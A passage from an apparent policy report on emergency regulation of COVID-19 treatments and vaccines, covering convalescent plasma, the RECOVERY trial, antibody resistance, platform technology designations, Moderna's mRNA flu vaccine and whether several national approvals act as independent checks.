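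The difference may not have been due to the plasma at all. *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (2020) explains that patients who joined the programme later were younger and healthier, more often received the antiviral remdesivir, and tended to get stronger plasma. WHO's chief scientist called the evidence "very low quality", according to Health Policy Watch's *US Food And Drug Administration Commissioner Walks Back Claims On Plasma Treatment*.

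FDA issued the authorization under public political pressure. The day before the briefing, Trump claimed without evidence that people at FDA were delaying treatments until after the November election. Days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that officials had put the authorization on hold because the data were too weak. In the headline of its announcement, FDA called the authorization "Another Achievement in Administration's Fight Against Pandemic".

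Pressure may not have decided the authorization, since the legal standard was low and Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who wanted better trials, thought the data met it. Pressure more clearly affected what the public heard about the evidence. Peter Marks, the FDA official responsible for vaccines and blood products, later said the authorization "could have been done better" but was not a "total catastrophe", according to Pink Sheet's *Analyzing the Evidence For The Convalescent Plasma EUA*.

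FDA was slow to narrow the authorization. The RECOVERY trial stopped testing plasma in January 2021 because plasma was not saving lives. In February, FDA limited the authorization to strong plasma for patients early in their hospital stay. Villa's *Clinical Memorandum* cites, as one reason, a trial of 160 older people with mild symptoms, in which 16% of those who got strong plasma within three days of falling ill became severely ill, compared with 31% on placebo. But those patients were not in hospital, and most hospital patients had been ill for longer.

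By December, investigators had reported several more trials in hospital patients, and most showed no benefit. In one, 33% of plasma recipients had serious adverse events, compared with 26% of other patients (Villa 2021, *Clinical Memorandum*). FDA then limited plasma to people with weak immune systems. The agency reports that it licensed strong plasma for that use in December 2024 and revoked the emergency authorization in August 2025. Plasma may therefore help some people, but FDA first authorized it for a much larger group.

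### The RECOVERY trial

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its leaders drafted the protocol. It ran in about 176 British hospitals with help from an existing national network of research staff. Almost any patient admitted with COVID-19 could join, unless a doctor thought the treatment would be unsafe for them.

Staff entered a few details on a website, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus a treatment. Staff filled in one main follow-up form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. Much of the remaining data came from routine health records. The main outcome was death within 28 days. In the plasma comparison, investigators had outcome data for 99% of patients.

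Like the Tumaini Ebola trial, RECOVERY was a platform trial, so investigators could add or drop treatments as it went on. A patient could take part in more than one comparison at once, and several treatments could share a usual-care group. By the time of *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, the team had published results for ten other treatments. The table gives final counts for five comparisons.

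| Treatment | First announced | Deaths with treatment | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 5 June 2020 | 421 of 1,561 (27%) | 790 of 3,155 (25%) |
| Dexamethasone | 16 June 2020 | 482 of 2,104 (23%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (26%) |
| Convalescent plasma | 15 January 2021 | 1,399 of 5,795 (24%) | 1,408 of 5,763 (24%) |
| Tocilizumab | 11 February 2021 | 621 of 2,022 (31%) | 729 of 2,094 (35%) |
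| Casirivimab–imdevimab, in patients with no antibodies of their own | 16 June 2021 | 396 of 1,633 (24%) | 451 of 1,520 (30%) |

The slightly higher death rate with hydroxychloroquine could have been due to chance, but the result made a worthwhile benefit very unlikely. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was the biggest success. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received it died, compared with 41% of those who did not. Many doctors had avoided steroids for fear that suppressing the immune system would help the virus. Without a trial, they might have kept avoiding steroids and giving hydroxychloroquine.

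Patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, but this is unlikely to have affected the counts of deaths much.

The first results took about 11 weeks, partly because a quarter of patients died within a month, so there were soon enough deaths for a comparison. The plasma comparison took more than seven months because British hospitals had far fewer COVID-19 patients in the summer.

### Antibodies that stopped working

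Each of the authorized antibodies attaches to one small area of the coronavirus's spike protein, and a mutation there can stop the antibody from binding. *FDA's Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* reports that the share of US virus samples expected to resist bamlanivimab, a single antibody, rose from about 5% in mid-January 2021 to 20% in mid-March. Doctors had no test to show which variant a patient had, so they could not give the drug only to people it would still help.

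Casirivimab and imdevimab bind to different places on the spike, which made resistance less likely, but the first Omicron variant escaped both. Sotrovimab worked against that variant but not the next one. Tixagevimab–cilgavimab, which doctors gave to people who respond poorly to vaccines, remained in use until early 2023. FDA formally revoked the authorizations for all three products in December 2024 because of resistant variants, according to MedPath's *FDA Revokes EUAs for Four Monoclonal Antibody Products*.

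A trial in 2020 could not have tested an antibody against variants that emerged later. To detect when a drug stops working against new variants, health agencies have to keep sequencing the virus and testing the drug against them in the laboratory. This worked reasonably well for bamlanivimab.

Bamlanivimab had the weakest evidence of the four. In its first trial, five of 309 treated patients went to hospital or an emergency department, compared with nine of 143 on placebo. This difference is encouraging, but it is based on only 14 patients. The developer then moved to a combination of two antibodies instead of running a large treatment trial of bamlanivimab alone. A later trial in nursing homes found that bamlanivimab prevented illness, so it probably did work. FDA was much more careful than it had been with plasma to limit the authorization to the kind of patient in the first trial, people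 at high risk who were not yet in hospital.

### What access outside trials cost

Hospitals that used hydroxychloroquine under the authorization were supposed to report each patient's outcome. By late May 2020, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million week-long courses, though nobody knew how many had reached patients. FDA had outcomes for only 1,763 people. About 32% had died, but nobody could tell whether more or fewer would have died without the drug. The RECOVERY trial assigned fewer than 1,763 people to hydroxychloroquine and settled the question, because it also followed similar patients who did not get the drug.

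The plasma programme was an even larger missed opportunity. The Mayo Clinic's analysis covered more than 35,000 patients. Randomly assigning a third of them to receive plasma or not would have produced a trial as large as RECOVERY's plasma comparison, probably before the FDA made its decision. About 5,800 patients would have gone without plasma, but RECOVERY's results suggest this would not have harmed them.

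Access to a treatment outside trials can also make it harder to recruit patients for them. David Boulware, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, warned in August 2020 that people who believed plasma saved 35% of lives would not accept a trial in which they might go without it. FDA told doctors that the authorization did not make plasma a new standard of care and encouraged them to enrol patients in trials. The number of patients the trials lost this way is hard to measure, because some trials also struggled to recruit when local outbreaks faded. Britain's chief medical officers asked doctors in April 2020 to use unproven treatments only in trials.

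The trials that did run were often too small. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* includes 14 unpublished trials with a total of 1,308 patients, or about 93 each. If a quarter of untreated patients die and a drug prevents one death in five, a trial of 93 people would have, on average, only about two fewer deaths in the treated group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit.

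Small trials can also mislead when their results are combined. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) describes ten other plasma trials with 1,495 patients in total. Their combined results suggested that plasma reduced deaths by 23%, though chance could explain this. Adding RECOVERY's patients lowered the estimate to 2%.

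### The case for early access

Bamlanivimab is the best argument for authorizing a drug early. The FDA revoked its authorization after 158 days, which included the deadliest winter of the American epidemic. If the agency had waited for a large trial, the virus might have become resistant before the results arrived and before anyone outside the trial had benefited. Patients could not wait either, because they had to receive the antibody within days of their first symptoms.

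Another argument for authorization is fairness. Arturo Casadevall, a senior researcher on the Mayo study, said that well-resourced hospitals could already get plasma, while understaffed hospitals serving poorer patients struggled with the paperwork. Authorization made plasma easier for those hospitals to get. FDA can also revoke an authorization if the treatment turns out not to work.

These arguments are convincing for the antibodies, because patients who received them had already done better in placebo-controlled trials. They are much weaker for hydroxychloroquine and plasma, because a trial also gives many patients early access to the treatment. Plasma was scarce, so some patients would have gone without it anyway, and a lottery would have been a fair way to share it. Casadevall was right about the paperwork, but a trial as simple as RECOVERY could have brought treatment to ordinary hospitals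 while also testing whether it worked.

Regulators also cannot count on correcting every mistake quickly. FDA acted within days on hydroxychloroquine but took most of a year to stop authorizing plasma for most hospital patients. Authorizations that FDA does not revoke can last for years, because the emergency declaration for COVID-19 drugs dates from March 2020 and will not end until 29 June 2027, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026).

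### A new drug with confident predictions

In the next pandemic, a company might ask FDA to authorize an AI-designed antiviral based on good results in cells and a model's prediction that enough of the drug will reach the lungs. Hydroxychloroquine had similar support, as well as a few reports from patients and decades of safety data. A new molecule would lack that safety record, so FDA would have even less reason to authorize it on predictions alone. Agreement between several models would add little support if they shared an error, as most of the hydroxychloroquine papers did.

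The antibody authorizations suggest a more reasonable minimum. FDA could require a placebo-controlled trial in several hundred patients, then authorize the drug only for similar patients while a larger trial continues. This would still leave a lot of uncertainty about safety. If none of 309 treated patients had a particular serious reaction, the risk could still be as high as one in 100, which may be acceptable for a dying patient but not for a healthy person. Bamlanivimab also came from the blood of a recovered patient, so a human body had already tolerated something very similar. There would be no such evidence for an antibody designed entirely by software.

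Until those results arrive, patients could get the drug through a platform trial that hospitals had set up before the outbreak. If the drug is very effective, as predicted, the trial need not take long. If a quarter of patients would die without the drug, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to show that it halves the death rate.

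## Platform technologies and lighter review of each product

A developer can skip some tests by putting a new active ingredient into a delivery system that has already been used in people. An mRNA vaccine, for example, is a strand of genetic code inside a lipid particle. If the lipids, the factory and the chemistry stay the same and only the code changes, the developer should mainly need new data on what that code does. The reusable part is called a platform technology.

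Products on one platform are likely to behave alike. allAfrica's *First mRNA Flu Shot Approved By FDA Bodes Well for Improving Drugs*, an essay by a biochemist who works on mRNA, explains that mRNA drugs made by the same methods reach the same tissues, trigger similar levels of immune response and break down in similar ways. Regulators have already relied on this similarity for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, whose main rat toxicity studies used the company's earlier mRNA vaccines in the same lipid particles. But each product's mRNA makes the body produce a different protein, and tests of earlier products cannot show what the new protein will do.

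### The American designation

Congress created a formal status for platforms in the 2023 Consolidated Appropriations Act. U.S. Code's *Platform technologies* sets three conditions:

- FDA has already approved a product that uses the technology.
- Preliminary evidence shows that the technology could go into more than one drug without harming quality, manufacturing or safety.
- The technology has a reasonable likelihood of making both the company's work and FDA's review significantly more efficient.

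A company can apply once it has asked to start human trials of another product, and FDA has 90 days to decide. If FDA agrees, the company can reuse data from the earlier product when it seeks full approval or emergency authorization. Another company can use the data only with the first one's permission.

FDA's *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024) gives examples of what can carry over from one product to the next, including tests of how long batches keep, some animal safety studies and findings from factory inspections. None of the examples is a trial of whether the new product works in people, and the law does not change the standards for approval. Companies with a designated platform also get more advice from FDA during development, but not automatic priority review.

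In its guidance, FDA asks for "minimal differences" between the old product and the new one. For an mRNA platform, that could mean strands of similar size and chemistry, nearly identical manufacturing, and evidence that changes in the sequence don't affect product quality. An AI-designed antigen unlike any natural protein could meet all of these conditions, because its mRNA uses the same four letters as any other. FDA also mentions differences in "biological effect", so reviewers could refuse to apply the old product's animal safety data to such an antigen, but the guidance sets no limit on how much an antigen may differ.

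The designation adds less than its name suggests, because companies could already reuse their own data where the science justified it. In BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*, Eva Temkin, a lawyer who advises drug companies, says they are unlikely to benefit much until their second or third submission using the same platform. The guidance was still a draft in late August 2026.

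At least two designations were active by the autumn of 2026. Krystal Biotech (2025) received one for a modified herpes virus that carries genes into cells, and Precigen (2026) received another in September for a platform based on a different virus. Both companies use their platforms for treatments, not preventive vaccines, so the designation is still largely untested for pandemic use.

### Sarepta

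The first designation, which FDA gave to Sarepta Therapeutics in June 2025, lasted less than two months. It covered AAVrh74, a virus that carries genes into muscle. Sarepta already sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that uses this virus, and wanted to use the same virus against limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a related group of diseases.

On 18 July, FDA revoked the designation after three patients died of acute liver failure. Two were children with Duchenne who could no longer walk, and the third was an adult in a limb-girdle trial, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). FDA said that, given the deaths, the evidence no longer showed that the virus could be used in more than one drug without making them less safe. Sarepta had announced the first death in March, before it received the designation. BioCentury's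 *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway’s future is uncertain* (2025) concludes that the revocation confirmed earlier doubts about granting the designation.

Revoking a designation stops a company from relying on it in new applications, but doesn't take products off the market. FDA had to halt the limb-girdle trials separately and ask Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company refused at first, then agreed within days.

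The deaths also show a safety advantage of platforms. The patients had different diseases and received different genes, but investigators had a reason to connect the cases because the same virus delivered the genes. If Sarepta had used an unrelated delivery system for each disease, a single death in the limb-girdle trial would have been much harder to interpret.

### What updated vaccines have needed

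Regulators reused data in this way long before Congress named the practice. Flu viruses change every year, so manufacturers replace the strains in their vaccines and keep the rest of the process. FDA does not require a new human trial for each change to a licensed killed-virus vaccine. The table shows how much human evidence regulators had on each updated version before people received it.

| Update | Human data on the new version | Other support |
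|---|---|---|
| Annual flu strains, US | None required | Manufacturing and laboratory tests; record of earlier versions |
| Annual flu strains, EU until 2015 | Antibody levels in at least 50 adults aged 18 to 60 and 50 older adults | The same |
| COVID-19 boosters for Omicron BA.4/5, US, August 2022 | None | Trials of a BA.1 version in about 600 adults per company; mouse studies |
| COVID-19 vaccines for XBB.1.5, US, September 2023 | Moderna: antibody levels in about 50 people; Pfizer: none | Manufacturing data; animal studies |
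| COVID-19 vaccines for KP.2, US, August 2024 | None | Manufacturing data; animal studies |

The 2022 boosters show how much time this can save. FDA advised manufacturers to add the BA.4/5 strains on 30 June and authorized the new boosters 62 days later. A trial large enough to measure protection against infection would have taken much longer, and the virus would probably have changed again before it ended.

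These updates carried fairly little risk because the antigens were familiar. The BA.4/5 spike differs from the original at only about 30 of its roughly 1,270 amino acids, and millions of people had already been exposed to it through infection. By contrast, nobody would have been exposed to a computer-designed antigen before its first trial.

A vaccine can cause unexpected harm even when manufacturers change only the strain. They made the 1976 swine flu vaccine by their usual method, but it caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, which experience with earlier flu vaccines had given no reason to expect. Later flu vaccines have carried a much smaller risk, of at most one or two extra cases per million.

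Pandemrix is an even closer precedent for platform review. European regulators approved it in 2008 as a "mock-up" containing a bird-flu strain, which GSK could later replace with the real pandemic strain. GSK did so in 2009, and the new version caused narcolepsy. Arepanrix, its Canadian counterpart, had a much weaker link to narcolepsy, which suggests that even products that look almost interchangeable can carry different risks.

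### The dispute over Moderna's flu vaccine

Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, mFLUSIVA, uses the same technology as the company's COVID-19 vaccine to deliver code for proteins from three flu viruses. Moderna still enrolled 40,805 adults aged 50 and over in a trial comparing it with a standard-dose flu shot over one season, according to HCPLive's *mFLUSIVA Receives FDA Approval for Influenza in Adults 50 and Older* (2026). People who received mFLUSIVA had 26.6% fewer laboratory-confirmed flu illnesses (95% confidence interval 16.7% to 35.4%).

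Moderna applied for approval of mFLUSIVA, its mRNA flu vaccine, in December 2025, and in February the FDA refused to review the application. Vinay Prasad, then the agency's vaccine chief, argued that it lacked an "adequate and well-controlled" study, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A new type of flu shot is coming*. His main objection was that Moderna had compared mFLUSIVA with a standard-dose shot. The CDC recommends a high-dose or otherwise strengthened vaccine for people aged 65 and over, so beating the standard dose did not show that mFLUSIVA was better than what they should already be getting. Moderna replied that the FDA had earlier accepted the comparison, according to BioSpace's *FDA Reverses Course on Moderna’s mRNA Flu Shot Application, Promising August Decision*.

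FDA reversed its decision within about two weeks and agreed to judge the vaccine separately for the two age groups. It would use the large trial for people aged 50 to 64, and a trial in 2,992 adults for older people. In that second trial, mFLUSIVA produced higher antibody levels than a high-dose vaccine against all four strains tested. The agency's nine outside advisers unanimously supported the vaccine in June, and FDA approved it on 5 August.

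FDA granted accelerated approval for older people, relying on antibody levels as a reasonable predictor of protection. It therefore requires Moderna to run another randomized trial of whether mFLUSIVA prevents flu better than the high-dose shot in this group. The final report is due in May 2030, and FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails to confirm a benefit.

Prasad had a good point about older people, but it was a poor reason to refuse the whole application, because a standard-dose shot is a normal comparison for someone aged 55. If FDA had accepted the design earlier, it should have raised the objection before 40,000 people joined the trial. Politics makes the episode harder to judge. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had repeatedly attacked mRNA vaccines, and in August 2025 his department cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth about $500 million, according to *FDA approves first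 mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026).

The argument was about which vaccine to use as the comparison. Experience with hundreds of millions of COVID-19 shots did not remove the need for a trial of whether this vaccine prevented flu. The platform should save more time on later versions. FDA's approval includes an agreed plan for annual strain changes, under which Moderna submits data on each update and waits for permission before selling it. The approval letter also lists a human antibody study of an updated version, but as a follow-up study, with first results due in April 2027.

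### A familiar carrier with an unfamiliar antigen

Moderna's products show why success with one antigen is little evidence that the next will work. An earlier version of its flu vaccine produced a weaker antibody response against influenza B than a licensed vaccine did, and the company changed the design. In its briefing document, FDA (2026) counts the trials of that earlier version as evidence about safety only. That is sensible. The side effects were still informative, since the lipids and the type of mRNA were much the same, but antibodies to the old antigens could not show how well the new ones worked.

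In October 2025, Moderna announced that another mRNA vaccine had failed, this one against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm babies before birth. In a trial of about 7,500 people, it prevented only 6% to 23% of infections, depending on how the company defined a case. The infant RSV vaccines described earlier were also mRNA products. These results do not count against the platform as a way to make and deliver a protein. But if a company's success with COVID-19 could not predict its results with natural viral proteins, that success is even weaker evidence about an antigen that has never existed in nature.

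A new antigen can also cause harm that manufacturing tests, such as those for purity, particle size and shelf life, would not detect. It might provoke antibodies against the patient's own tissue, for example, or make a later infection worse. Regulators therefore need to ask, for each kind of evidence, whether the new antigen could change the result. Shelf-life data can often carry over. A toxicity study of the lipids can also carry over if the dose is the same, but it does not replace a study of the new protein.

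A defect in the carrier, by contrast, can affect every product that uses it. The mRNA COVID-19 vaccines caused rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, and nobody knows for certain whether the cause was the spike protein or something the vaccines share with other mRNA products. Investigators found no cases within 42 days of vaccination in the two main mFLUSIVA trials. But only about 22,000 people received the vaccine in those trials, so by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as one in 7,000. They were also all at least 50, so the trials did not measure the risk to young men. Moderna has agreed to study heart inflammation and Guillain-Barré syndrome among people who receive the vaccine in ordinary use, but the final report is not due until the end of 2031.

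A government that put all its pandemic vaccines on one platform might have to stop using all of them at once if the platform had a fault (a common-cause failure). People could then be left with no vaccine while investigators looked for the cause. Buying from several companies would not help much if they all used the same carrier. Keeping a second, unrelated platform ready would cost more, but it would give doctors an alternative.

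### The case for platforms in an emergency

The strongest reason to use a platform in a pandemic is that the alternative, a new antigen in a new carrier, is usually worse. It leaves investigators with two unknowns, and even a large trial could miss a rare harm from either. If 100 million people have already received the carrier in another vaccine, and it seriously harms one person in 50,000, there would have been about 2,000 cases, and health agencies would have had a much better chance of noticing them. The newness of mRNA technology was a reasonable worry in 2020, but it is a much weaker one now, at least for harms that appear within a few years. NPR's *A new flu vaccine geared to older people is coming soon* (2026) quotes Brian Hooker of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, who calls the technology "just too new".

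Much of the testing that a platform avoids would reveal little about the new antigen. mFLUSIVA has a shelf life of 12 months, and confirming directly that a new vaccine lasts as long would take a year. If nearly identical products have lasted that long, regulators can extrapolate from them and continue to test stored doses while people use the vaccine. Holding back a vaccine for a year to repeat the test could lead to many deaths and would not make the antigen any safer.

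Factories that already use a platform can also start sooner, as the Serum Institute did when it used the ChAdOx1 platform to make doses against Bundibugyo virus. Experts normally choose flu strains in February for the vaccines people receive in the autumn. mRNA vaccines take less time to make, so manufacturers could wait longer to see which strains are spreading, or respond to one that appears unexpectedly. The time saved would be far more valuable in a flu pandemic than in an ordinary winter.

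Platforms have a further advantage when people don't trust the AI that designed the antigen. The AI cannot have influenced data on the carrier that scientists collected before the AI existed. If regulators also require the same lipids, dose and factory process as before, the AI controls only the antigen.

These are good reasons to carry over all the evidence about the carrier, even for an emergency authorization, but they don't justify shortening the trial of the antigen. For a small change to a natural strain, antibody results from a few hundred people would be a reasonable standard, and regulators have often accepted less. An AI-designed antigen with no close natural relative should go through an efficacy trial, even in a carrier that millions of people have already received. The time developers save on the carrier would help them start that trial sooner.

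## Whether several national approvals are independent checks

A pandemic vaccine normally goes to many countries, and each country's regulator has to allow it. If one agency overlooks a problem with a new antigen, another may still notice it. But regulators often use each other's assessments when making their own decisions (a practice called regulatory reliance), so ten approvals may involve far fewer than ten reviews.

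### Who reviews what

| Arrangement | What each participant reviews | What it takes from others |
|---|---|---|
| WHO Emergency Use Listing | WHO reviews the essential data; countries may check little beyond local matters | Countries take WHO's assessment |
| UK International Recognition Procedure | The UK regulator makes a targeted assessment | Another regulator's full assessment |
| Access Consortium | Each agency reviews one part of the application | The other agencies' reports on the remaining parts |
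| Project Orbis | Each agency reviews the application | Other agencies' questions and FDA's data analysis |
| African Medicines Agency | Experts from national agencies review jointly | Each country takes their opinion, then decides |

According to a WHO presentation (2022), countries can rely on WHO's emergency listing directly or through a regional network. WHO shares its reports with all regulators, but each country still has to permit the vaccine itself and monitor it afterwards. For prequalification, its ordinary route for vaccines, WHO relies on the regulator of the country where the product is made (WHO, 2026). Dozens of countries can therefore rely on a WHO decision that itself builds on one national agency's review.

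Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a rule against such chains. According to its *International Recognition Procedure* (2025), it recognises approvals from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States and the European Union only if the foreign agency did its own full review. The company must submit every version of that agency's assessment report and disclose any refusal by another recognised regulator. The MHRA then takes 60 days for simple cases and 110 for others, including any product whose active substance is the first of its kind, compared with 210 days under its ordinary timetable.

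The Access Consortium links the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If three of them share an application, one might review the manufacturing data, another the laboratory and animal studies, and the third the human trials. The consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021) allows 90 days for these assessments and 25 days for the other agencies to comment on them. Each agency then makes its own decision. Three approvals can therefore depend on a single agency's thorough review of the trial data, with the other two agencies reading only its report.

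Reviews are more separate in Project Orbis, which FDA started in 2019 for cancer drugs and which now has eight partner agencies. But the agencies hold regular calls and show each other their questions before sending them to the company, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. This is efficient because one reviewer's good question helps everyone, but it may also lead the reviewers to concentrate on the same issues.

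The African Medicines Agency opened in Kigali in October 2025 and deals mainly with vaccines and other complex products. By July 2026, 33 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty (Adepoju, 2026, *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*). The agency's opinions do not bind national regulators. In a pilot of this approach, African experts assessed 21 products, endorsing 12, rejecting two and deferring seven (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026, *The African Medicines Agency*).

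Several of these arrangements would be of little use for a vaccine authorized in an emergency. The MHRA accepts conditional approvals but not emergency ones, the Access Consortium does not jointly review either kind, and Project Orbis covers only cancer. Countries without a large regulator would depend mainly on WHO. African countries may have another option, because the new agency plans to take on emergency assessments by 2030.

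### How much another approval adds

Suppose a vaccine has a serious flaw, and each of n regulators has a probability Q of missing it. If their misses are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is Q^n. With Q = 0.5 and four regulators, this is about 6%.

Engineers use a simple correction for safeguards that can fail together. They assume that a share β of the misses has a common cause, such as a trial too short to reveal the harm, and that every regulator then misses the flaw. The remaining misses are separate mistakes by individual agencies. The common cause occurs with probability βQ, and all n agencies make separate mistakes with probability ((1 − β)Q)^n. The probability that everyone misses the flaw is therefore about:

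βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

With Q = 0.5, n = 4 and β = 0.8, this gives 0.4 + 0.1^4, or about 40%. The table shows the result for other numbers of regulators, still with Q = 0.5.

| Regulators | No common cause | β = 0.2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 13% | 40% |
| 61 | Almost 0% | 10% | 40% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the right values depend on the flaw. For Pandemrix, β would be close to 1, because no agency could find narcolepsy in trials too small to show it. For an arithmetic mistake in a company's report, β could be much lower. When β is high, adding regulators barely helps. With four agencies, reducing β from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 40% to 13%, while adding another 57 agencies with β still at 0.8 leaves it at 40%.

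The formula gives the chance that no regulator notices the flaw. If one regulator does notice it, people in other countries are protected only if their own regulators hear about it and act.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Under the law at the time, the company could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly returned the application because the safety evidence was incomplete. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She then asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which it did not have.

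Canada's regulator let Richardson-Merrell sell thalidomide from April 1961. The drug stayed on sale there until March 1962, about three months after manufacturers withdrew it in West Germany and Britain because of birth defects. More than 100 Canadian children were born with these defects. The FDA never approved the drug for sedation, but Richardson-Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors for loosely run trials, and some American children were harmed too.

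The two agencies reached different decisions about the same drug from the same company, so a second review can produce a different answer. Kelsey reached hers without a new trial, by applying a stricter standard of evidence and reading a medical journal. But her doubts did not protect Canadians. Thalidomide is also weak evidence about how often many regulators fail together, because Britain and West Germany did not then require a regulator to judge a drug's safety before it went on sale.

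### Sputnik V in Brazil

By late April 2021, the developers of Sputnik V, a Russian COVID-19 vaccine, could cite approvals from 61 national regulators. Ten Brazilian states had asked to import it. A new law allowed Anvisa, Brazil's regulator, to decide within seven working days by relying on an assessment report from one of several foreign agencies, including Russia's, but the states did not supply one.

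Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, asked the regulators that had approved Sputnik V for their assessment reports. *Voto nº 120/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA* (Campos, 2021), the decision on importing the vaccine, describes the replies. Mexico and Angola cited confidentiality, and the Philippines had authorized the vaccine without preparing a report. Only Argentina sent one, a summary that gave no opinion of its own on the vaccine's quality. Argentine officials had also visited a factory that was not due to supply Brazil. Twenty-three countries told Brazil's diplomats that they were not yet using the vaccine.

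Anvisa therefore examined the developers' own documents, which it had from a separate application, and sent inspectors to Russia. On 26 April it refused the imports. The developers had not supplied the main trial's database, so Anvisa could not check the claimed efficacy. They had supplied characterisation data on only one development batch of the active substance, and Anvisa considered the tests insufficient. They also had not shown that the commercial vaccine matched the one used in trials.

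The most disputed objection concerned adenoviruses, common viruses used to carry the vaccine's genetic material into cells. The developers had altered them so they would not multiply in the body, but Anvisa said some in the second dose still could.

The developers replied that they had never found any such virus. They said that Anvisa's inspectors had seen all the relevant documents and sites, and that 61 regulators had confirmed the vaccine's safety and efficacy (Valente, 2021, *Entities behind Sputnik V question Anvisa's decision*). *Sputnik V backers sue Brazilian health watchdog over criticism of Russian jab* (Fortune, 2021) reports that the Russian fund behind the vaccine called the refusal political and threatened to sue for defamation. The fund pointed out that Anvisa had not tested any samples. Anvisa's president agreed, but said the evidence of multiplying viruses came from the developers'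 own documents.

The developers' objection to one of Anvisa's claims had some merit. An Anvisa manager said that the finished vaccine contained 300 times as much of this virus as the FDA allows, according to Valente (2021), in *Anvisa*. The developers' specification permitted up to 1,000 of these viruses in a dose of 100 billion particles. The FDA guidance that Anvisa cited, which is for gene therapies, would permit about three. The first limit is 300 times the second, so the manager seems to have compared the two limits rather than comparing a measurement of the vaccine with the FDA limit.

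Other parts of the reply were weaker. The developers said only that the factories had promised to validate that filtration reliably kept the vaccine sterile. The 61 approvals were not much of an answer either, since Anvisa had asked for the reasoning behind them and received one thin report. Some of those regulators may have reviewed the vaccine carefully. India, for example, had considered new evidence from 1,600 participants in Indian trials. But if most had relied on the Russian data or on Russia's decision, the 61 approvals were little stronger as evidence than a few would have been.

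Anvisa's refusal did not prove that Sputnik V was dangerous. Brazil later allowed imports with many conditions, according to Pink Sheet's *Brazil Regulator Rejects Sputnik V Vaccine Citing Serious Quality & Safety Concerns*.

### When reliance is worth the lost independence

The case for reliance is strongest in countries that would otherwise wait years for a product. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* reports that products endorsed in the African pilot became available in four regions of the continent in under three months. Approval in some of those countries normally takes 24 to 48 months. In a pandemic, far more people could die during a delay that long than a second review would save.

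A small agency may add little by reviewing a vaccine on its own. Suppose a large regulator has a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and an agency with a few reviewers has a 95% chance. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, the second review reduces the chance of missing the flaw only from 50% to 47.5%. The small agency could use its staff better by checking that the vaccine entering the country is the approved one and by monitoring the people who receive it.

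Pooling experts can also improve the main review. If a joint team missed the flaw 30% of the time, it would do better than four separate agencies with Q = 0.5 and β = 0.8, where all four would miss it together 40% of the time. Delese Mimi Darko, who heads the African Medicines Agency, argues that Africa has enough expertise but coordinates it poorly.

The risk is much greater when large agencies rely on each other. Two regulators that each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw would both miss it 25% of the time if they worked independently, but 50% of the time if one simply adopted the other's conclusion. Everyone who relies on that conclusion is then exposed to the same mistake. The most sensible arrangement is for small agencies to rely on others while at least two or three large ones keep their reviews separate, particularly for an AI-designed antigen with no close natural relative.

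### What regulators could duplicate cheaply

Even when regulators review a product separately, they usually read the same company's data from the same trials, and many follow the same international guidelines. If those guidelines omit a test that an unfamiliar antigen needs, the agencies that follow them may all fail to ask for it.

But agencies don't have to examine the data in the same way. The FDA routinely obtains the records of individual trial participants and analyses them again. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on companies' analyses, though it began piloting the analysis of raw data in 2022. Agencies can also inspect different sites and consult different advisory panels. The table gives a rough cost for duplicating each part of the review.

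| Part of review | What a second regulator could do | What it might find | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Analyse the participants' records again | Errors or misleading choices in the company's analysis | Low |
| Serious illnesses in the trial | Have doctors reclassify them without knowing who got the vaccine | Harms wrongly attributed to something else | Low |
| Expert advice | Ask a separate panel before it sees the first panel's view | Questions the first panel overlooked | Low |
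| Product quality | Test a few vials in its own laboratory | Contamination or the wrong ingredient | Low if the laboratory already exists |
| Factories and clinics | Visit sites that the first regulator did not inspect | Poor manufacturing or unreliable trial records | Moderate |
| The trial itself | Require another trial in different people | A chance result or a badly designed first trial | Very high |

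Reanalysing the trial results is probably the best value, because a few statisticians can check a trial that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It can also expose some fabricated data, but not a harm that nobody recorded or one that appeared only after the trial ended.

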